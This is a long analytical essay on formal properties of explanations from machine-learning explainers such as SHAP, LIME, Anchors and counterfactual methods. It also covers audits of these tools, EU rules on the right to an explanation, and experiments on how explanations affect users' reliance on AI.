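The instance (0,1,1,1) belongs to class 0, but the calculation gives it the same four scores. The conversion therefore returns the same three literals, now as the reason for class 0. The two instances get identical explanations for different classes, and neither explanation includes the one feature on which the instances differ. The scores are already exact, so computing them more accurately would not help.

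This version of SHAP satisfies success under both conversions. An instance's scores add up to 1 minus the share of the feature space that belongs to its class. If the classifier has more than one output, this sum is positive, so at least one literal has a positive score.

LIME lacks even this guarantee. A simplified LIME can explain the exclusive-or classifier at (0,0) by flipping each feature independently with probability p and fitting a linear model to the results. It then gives both f1 = 0 and f2 = 0 a weight of 1 − 2p in favour of class 0. At p = 1/2 the weights are zero, so no literal favours the class. Depending on the interpretation, this is either no explanation, which violates success, or an empty explanation, which violates non-triviality.

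LIME has a further problem with coherence because it fits a new linear model for each instance. Even if we replaced its weights with sufficient reasons for these models' predictions, the reasons could conflict, as they can whenever an explainer uses more than one surrogate.

### Audits of Anchors and LIME

Two audits from 2019 checked how well the explanations hold over the whole feature space. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets and used XPlainer to test explanations from Anchors and LIME. They call an explanation optimistic if some instance matches it but receives a different class, and pessimistic if it would still guarantee the class with some of its literals removed.

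Anchors gave optimistic explanations for more than 99% of instances on two datasets and more than 80% on two others. LIME's explanations were often more pessimistic than those from Anchors, but neither tool was consistently better at avoiding optimistic explanations. LIME's figures depend on which literals one takes from its weights.

For example, Anchors explained a pit viper's classification as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset matches this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the explanation is invalid even on the dataset. It also conflicts with any feasible explanation of the toad's class.

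The percentages sound worse than they are, because a single exception anywhere in the feature space makes an explanation optimistic. A rule with a precision of 0.99 counts as optimistic even though it meets Anchors' guarantee. Narodytska and co-authors addressed this in the other 2019 audit with model counting, which estimates how many instances satisfy a logical formula. A rule's error rate over the whole feature space can be calculated by counting the instances that match it and how many of those have a different class. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the audit found a significant likelihood of a wrong prediction among the instances that matched an explanation.

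*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors on decision trees at the default threshold, first with the training data and then with uniformly sampled data. Using both settings takes account of the objection that Anchors is only meant to be precise under its own distribution, while model counting gives every instance equal weight. The explanations were neither precise nor short in either setting. They often included features that the tree had not tested for the instance, which suggests that some literals were unnecessary.

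The 2019 and 2022 studies checked explanations one at a time. Siala and colleagues tested coherence more directly in 2025. They used a solver to check whether any instance could satisfy two rules for different classes, given known constraints on the features. They call it "negative overlap" when one can.

They illustrate the test with two rules. One predicts 1 for people with a salary, a size other than 140, an age above 10, the colour blue and a weight above 80. The other predicts 0 for people with a size above 120 and a weight below 85. A constraint specifies that people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or older. Both rules apply, for example, to a salaried 30-year-old with the colour blue, a size of 150 and a weight of 82. Siala and colleagues also found negative overlap when they applied the test to rules from Anchors, so the incoherence of Anchors has been measured as well as shown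 in theory.

Marques-Silva co-wrote both 2019 audits and the 2025 study, and he works on the formal methods these papers favour. This possible bias is less of a concern than it would be for a survey or a benchmark score, because anyone with access to the model can check a counterexample with one query.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations describe how a decision could have been different. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate their axioms for these explanations with a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing).

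| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

They distinguish five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons are parts of the instance whose absence would change the class, and sufficient reasons are values whose presence would change it. The table applies each type to a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, for which the classifier predicts the mountain. The table omits counterfactuals that specify both features.

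| Type | Condition on a set of literals E | Counterfactuals for the mild day | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | E is non-empty and every instance of the class contains it | none | no |
| Sceptical necessary | E is part of the instance, and replacing all its values by any others changes the class | {mild}; {climbing} | no |
| Global sufficient | no instance that contains E belongs to the class | {hot}; {reading} | yes |
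| Sceptical sufficient | as for global sufficient, and E contains only new values | {hot}; {reading} | no |
| Credulous sufficient | E contains only new values, and putting them into this instance changes the class | {hot}; {freezing}; {reading}; {skiing} | yes |

Freezing weather is only a credulous reason for going to the cinema, because the climber would go there when it is freezing, but a skier goes to the mountain.

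Success has the same definition as before. Validity splits into several axioms. Strong validity requires that no instance containing E belong to the original class, while weak validity requires only that putting E into the instance change its class. Sceptical validity requires that replacing exactly the values in E always change the class. Novelty requires E to contain only new values, and coreness requires it to contain only literals shared by every instance of the class. The remaining axioms are feasibility, non-triviality and equivalence.

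The table explains the seven conflicts that Amgoud and Cooper prove between these axioms, all of which involve success.

| Axioms that conflict with success | Why |
|---|---|
| non-triviality, coreness | the instances of a class may have no literal in common |
| feasibility, sceptical validity | no part of the instance may be enough to guarantee a change |
| novelty, strong validity | every set that guarantees a change may include a value the instance already has |
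| non-triviality, feasibility, novelty | E cannot consist only of old values and only of new ones |
| feasibility, weak validity | giving the instance values it already has changes nothing |
| non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | two instances of the same class may share no literal |
| non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | two instances of the same class may use up all the literals between them |

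Success conflicts with sceptical validity when, for example, a classifier chooses the cinema for a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. It can still choose the cinema if the temperature alone, the activity alone, or both change, so no sceptical necessary reason exists. Every conflict between the axioms must involve success, because an explainer that returns nothing satisfies the other eight.

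None of the nine axioms corresponds to coherence, but strong validity has a similar effect when there are only two classes. A global sufficient reason against class 0 is then a sufficient reason for class 1, and vice versa. By the earlier proof, reasons against different classes cannot clash.

With three or more classes, global sufficient reasons against different classes can match the same instance without any error. In the outing example, {reading} rules out the mountain and {hot} rules out the cinema. Both apply to a hot day with a friend who likes reading, and the classifier chooses the beach. An instance cannot match a global sufficient reason against every class, because the classifier would have no class left to assign.

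Coherence would be the wrong requirement for credulous reasons, because a clash proves an error only between explanations meant to hold wherever they apply. In the exclusive-or classifier, changing f1 to 1 moves (0,0) from class 0 to class 1 and (0,1) from class 1 to class 0. Both instances therefore have {f1 = 1} as a counterfactual, but for opposite changes in class. Both counterfactuals are true, because each describes one change to one instance with the other feature held fixed.

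Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous reasons. These explainers differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change. Credulous reasons always exist in principle, but an explainer may violate success if it considers only changes that people can make. For example, a refused applicant cannot become younger, and perhaps no change to her other features would reverse the refusal.

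Credulous reasons are also easy to check. If the classifier is a known Boolean formula, the check takes one substitution and one evaluation, whereas checking a global sufficient reason is co-NP-complete. Amgoud and Cooper also claim linear time for checking that a counterfactual changes a minimal set of features, but this cannot be right for arbitrary formulas unless P = NP. If the instance is all zeros and the counterfactual changes every feature to 1, confirming that no smaller change would work requires showing that every instance except the counterfactual has the same class as the original, which is as hard as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable.

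### The explainers compared

In the table, "proved" means that a theorem or an explicit counterexample settles the entry, "measured" means that the entry rests on an audit, and "interpretation" means that it depends on how one reads the output. Validity and irreducibility refer to the instances that the explainer consults. The LIME and SHAP entries assume that the scores are converted into literals in one of the two ways above, and the SHAP entries also assume exact scores.

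| Explainer | Success | Validity | Coherence | Irreducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasons over the whole feature space | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Minimal reasons from a sample, including the 2025 method | yes (proved) | yes, on the sample (proved) | no (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Argumentation-based functions with the universal rule | no (proved) | yes, on the sample (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
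| Irrefutable and surrogate explainers | yes (proved) | yes, on the sample (proved) | yes (proved) | no (proved) |
| The 2022 abstraction of Anchors and LIME | yes (proved) | yes, on the fragment (proved) | no (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Anchors | yes, if the search can reach the whole instance (proved) | no (proved and measured) | no (proved and measured) | yes for an exact search (proved); apparently not in practice (measured) |
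| LIME | depends on how one counts an empty selection (interpretation) | no (measured; interpretation) | no guarantee (interpretation) | no (measured; interpretation) |
| SHAP | yes (proved; interpretation) | no (proved; interpretation) | no (proved; interpretation) | only if one keeps a single literal (proved; interpretation) |
| Credulous counterfactuals | yes, unless some changes are off limits (proved) | weak validity only (proved) | not a suitable requirement (interpretation) | depends on how the explainer selects changes (proved) |

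## What the choice of properties means for trust

No sample-based explainer can satisfy every axiom, so someone has to choose among them. Amgoud and her co-authors choose coherence because people need true explanations, and success because people have a right to some explanation. Both arguments depend on claims about users and the law that the theorems do not prove.

### From incoherence to misplaced trust

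Written out in full, the argument for coherence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If two explanations of different classes clash, at least one of them is false of the classifier.
2. A person who relies on a false explanation will mispredict the classifier.
3. Trust in an explainer is justified only if people can rely on its explanations without mispredicting the classifier.
4. So trust in an incoherent explainer is misplaced.

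The first premise is a theorem, provided that an explanation claims to guarantee its class.

As an example of the second, suppose that the classifier from the six-instance sample decides on loans. It approves applicants who either have a steady job (f1) and savings (f2) or own a home (f3) and have a guarantor (f4). It refuses an applicant who has only savings. On the sample, "no guarantor" is a minimal reason for refusing her. She concludes that no other change will help while she lacks a guarantor, so she doesn't look for a job. In fact, she would get the loan if she had a steady job as well as her savings.

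She could have spotted the problem from the explanation of someone else's approval. "Has a steady job" is a minimal reason for approval on the same sample, and it conflicts with "no guarantor" for an applicant who has a job but no guarantor, as she would after finding work. However, the second premise holds only if people apply the false explanation to a case where it fails, since otherwise they make no mistake.

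The third premise is the weakest. People reasonably rely on maps and weather forecasts that contain some errors, and an incoherent explainer may likewise mislead people only rarely. Even if we accept all three premises, they show only that incoherent explainers don't deserve full trust. Coherent explainers may not deserve it either, since their explanations can all be false.

Trust in an explainer also differs from trust in the classifier. If an explainer correctly reports that a bank's model refuses everyone from a certain district, that is a good reason to trust the explainer and distrust the model.

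### When a user sees only one explanation

The refused applicant never sees the letter explaining another customer's approval, so one could object that incoherence between the two letters makes no difference to her.

But a false explanation misleads her even if she never sees the one it conflicts with. If anything, she is worse off for not seeing the other one, because she cannot discover the problem. She depends on the bank to have chosen an explainer that does not produce such errors.

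This reply is a better defence of truth than of coherence. Her concern is whether her own explanation is true, and replacing the other customer's explanation would make the pair coherent without helping her. Coherence is more useful to people who can compare many explanations, such as a regulator or a consumer organisation.

### Rules that hold usually

Another objection is that people may understand "refused because you have no guarantor" as a rule with exceptions. On that reading, two explanations can conflict on a few instances and still both be acceptable.

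If an explanation only has to hold for more than half of the cases it matches, under one fixed distribution, coherence is only partly preserved. Different classes still cannot have identical explanations, because more than half of the same cases would have to belong to each class. But nested explanations for different classes can both hold. For example, if a model refuses 95 of 100 applicants without guarantors and approves the five who have both a job and savings, "no guarantor" usually leads to refusal, while "no guarantor, a job and savings" always leads to approval. Explanations for different classes can also both hold if they are merely compatible.

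This is enough for some purposes. If a bank wants to forecast how many loan applications its model will reject, ignoring five exceptions in a hundred makes little difference.

A rule that holds for 95% of people without guarantors is less satisfactory for the applicant, who wants to reverse the decision and is therefore looking for the exceptions. The rule leaves out the change that would help her most. A company that offers explanations of this kind should at least state how often they hold and for which population, as Anchors does with its precision and coverage.

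### The right to an explanation

Amgoud and colleagues base their argument for success on a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

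The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract. An operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the company sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear indications that this information did not match the assessment actually used. In terms of the axioms, the company had given her an explanation, but the explanation was apparently false.

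As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the CJEU held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision, even when another company signs the contract, if that company draws strongly on the score.

The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Several parts of the judgment bear on the choice of axioms:

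- The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining its decision.
- The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.
- A court may find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
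- A company that considers the information a trade secret, or that would reveal other people's data, must submit it to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

The Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. According to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, and the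 law firm COBALT notes that they include those used to assess creditworthiness.

Article 86 appears to be in force already, but it is doubtful whether anyone can invoke it against a credit-scoring system before December 2027. The reference copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it takes effect. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, keeps that date but postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on the earlier date and that those rules follow on the later one.

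Under the amended transitional rules, high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

So for now, refused applicants depend mainly on the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amending it too, but the amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

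### Would repeating the application be enough?

The trivial explainer never gives a false explanation, but returning the whole instance would almost certainly not satisfy the law. The GDPR already gives people a separate right to a copy of their data, so a bank that sends back the application has not explained anything. The application also includes features that the model ignores, so the applicant cannot tell which of her data mattered.

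The same difficulty grows with the length of an explanation. One superfluous literal does little harm, and the law does not require irreducibility as such, but a 14-literal explanation like the one for the antelope is much harder to defend as concise. The surrogate explainer gives shorter explanations, but these describe a substitute model, whereas the CJEU requires an account of what the company actually did.

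The legal argument therefore supports success, but it also limits how much brevity an explainer can give up. Amgoud and colleagues use it only to support success.

Moreover, the applicant's right is against the company, which may use more than one explainer. If a function that returns sufficient reasons returns nothing for her, the company can tell her which changes to her data would have led to approval. The CJEU mentions this kind of information, and one query per proposed change is enough to check it. A company can thus respect the right to an explanation while using an explainer that violates success, as long as it has something else to send when that explainer returns nothing.

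### Saying nothing

Whether silence is better than a possibly false explanation depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an explanation benefits the applicant by b if it is true and harms her by h if it is false, while silence does neither. If the explanation is false with probability p, giving it is better on average when (1 − p)b > ph, or equivalently when p < b/(b + h). If a false explanation does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the company should stay silent unless the explanation is more than 75% likely to be true.

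The argumentation-based explainers do not apply such a test. They withhold explanations because of conflicts between them, so they can discard true explanations and return false ones. They also left many instances unexplained in the 2023 experiments.

An explainer can also leave some kinds of predictions unexplained more often than others. On the hiking sample, one of these functions explains every negative prediction and no positive ones. If a bank's explainer instead explained only approvals, every refused applicant would be left without a reason.

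A company can often avoid the choice by making claims only about past cases. "Nobody without a guarantor received a loan last year" may be true of the records even if lacking a guarantor is not a sufficient reason for refusal. Such statements never conflict with each other, because they describe only cases that have already occurred. However, they support no firm conclusion about a new case, including the applicant's own after she finds a job.

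A company that can query its own model can do better by testing the explanation before sending it. It randomly draws instances that match the explanation and checks whether the model gives them all the same class. In the loan example, "has a steady job" fails for three of the eight instances it matches, so the chance that ten random queries all miss the error is (5/8)¹⁰, or about 1%. But if a rule fails for only one matching instance in a thousand, the company needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. After finding one, it can add a literal that excludes it and test again.

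### Applicants, auditors and developers

How useful each axiom is depends on the audience. In their 2023 paper, Amgoud and colleagues defend success because it guarantees feedback to end users, and they recommend covering many classes when the audience is the classifier's designers. We can extend the comparison to outside auditors.

| Person | What the person sees | Most useful properties | Less important |
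|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | one explanation, of her own case | success, feasibility, truth beyond the sample, brevity | completeness; coherence with explanations she never sees |
| Auditor | explanations of many cases | completeness, and clashes that reveal errors | brevity |
| Developer | the model and its data | irreducibility, an explanation for every class | an explanation for every instance |

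The applicant needs an explanation that is true of her case and remains true when she changes something. Validity on a sample does not guarantee this. A counterfactual may serve her better if she wants a different decision, and a sufficient reason may serve her better if she wants to dispute the bank's policy.

Auditors need completeness because an explainer that can choose among reasons can omit a discriminatory one. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a low income and also refuses every woman. For a woman with a low income, {low income} and {woman} are both minimal sufficient reasons. An explainer that returns only the first for her satisfies success, coherence and irreducibility over the whole feature space. The auditor can see the discrimination only if they also see the explanation for a woman with a high income.

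An auditor can also use coherence as a test, but it is informative only if the explainer was not designed to pass it. A surrogate explainer never produces a clash, even if the surrogate badly misrepresents the original model. The full list of sample-based reasons usually contains many clashes, and each one indicates an error. Auditors may therefore learn more from an incoherent explainer, although its output could badly mislead an applicant.

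Developers can follow up each clash with a query, and they also benefit from irreducibility. If {milk = 1} is enough to classify an animal as a mammal on the available data, a developer learns that the data contain no case showing whether the model needs anything else. For this purpose, it matters little that a few animals have no explanation.

### Similar costs for feature scores

Other impossibility theorems apply to methods that assign scores to features, such as SHAP. Again, the properties involved seem less reasonable once one considers what a user wants to do with the explanation.

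Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two requirements for attribution scores. The scores should show users how a limited change to their data could change a decision, and a small difference in the data should not greatly change the scores. They prove that no method can guarantee both for every model.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a model rejects applicants whose value is between 3 and 7 and accepts everyone else, and applicants can change their value by at most 2.5. An applicant at 4 can get accepted only by moving down, so her score must be negative, while an applicant at 6 can get accepted only by moving up, so his score must be positive. If the score changes gradually between them, it must be zero somewhere. A score of zero gives no direction, even though everyone between 4 and 6 could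 reverse the decision by moving one way or the other.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss one way around the theorem, which is to let a method return several sets of scores. An applicant at 5 could then receive both answers, just as an explainer can return several sufficient reasons for one instance.

The other result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues, 2024), limits what users can infer from scores with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. Second, the scores for a sum of simpler models are, roughly, the sums of their scores. SHAP has both properties. The paper proves that, when the class of possible models is rich enough, such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how the model behaves near an instance.

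Again, a model with one feature shows the source of the problem. Two models give the following probabilities of approval, and the three income levels are equally common:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For an applicant with a middle income, the score for income has to be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 under both models, because the scores must add up to this difference and income is the only feature. A higher income would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, so she needs to know which model she faces, but she cannot learn this from the score.

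Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For this applicant, a single query with a higher income would be enough.

### What experiments show about users

The argument from trust assumes that people rely on explanations and that errors therefore mislead them. Recent experiments support part of this, though most concern explanations in ordinary language.

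Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered difficult questions after seeing prepared responses from a fictional language model. They varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw both versions of each feature.

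Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for incorrect answers contained contradictions. Participants relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. This suggests that people can use a contradiction as a warning, but the evidence is limited. The contradictions arose naturally in the responses, so those three explanations may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

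The contradictions also occurred within a single response. Readers get no such warning from an incoherent explainer. "It gives milk" for an antelope and "it has feathers" for a crow both look fine, even when read together. To notice the clash, a reader has to imagine an animal with both properties and ask how the classifier would label it.

Long explanations may make errors harder to notice. Summarizing earlier work, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe long textual explanations that sound plausible without closely checking their accuracy or logic. One participant in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues said that more explanation would make it easier to rely on ChatGPT. These findings concern prose, and a list of 14 conditions might well impress people less.

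People who already trust a system seem to check it less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often in their decisions (r = 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (r = −0.29). Trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of evidence, and the correlations do not show which caused which. But one participant reported checking the system's claims because of distrust, which is the causal direction the argument from trust would predict.

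The form of an explanation matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by whether participants followed the AI's advice. Participants received either no explanation, a counterfactual with a single alternative value, or a counterfactual with an interval of values. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features, because participants in every group then followed the AI in most scenarios. More reliance is desirable only when the AI is right, so this result alone does not favour intervals.

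None of these studies tested coherence, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A direct test would give one group coherent explanations and another group incoherent ones, of similar length and from the same classifier. Participants would then predict the classifier's output for new cases, including some where the incoherent explanations conflict. To separate coherence from truth, the experiment would also need a third group that receives coherent but false explanations.
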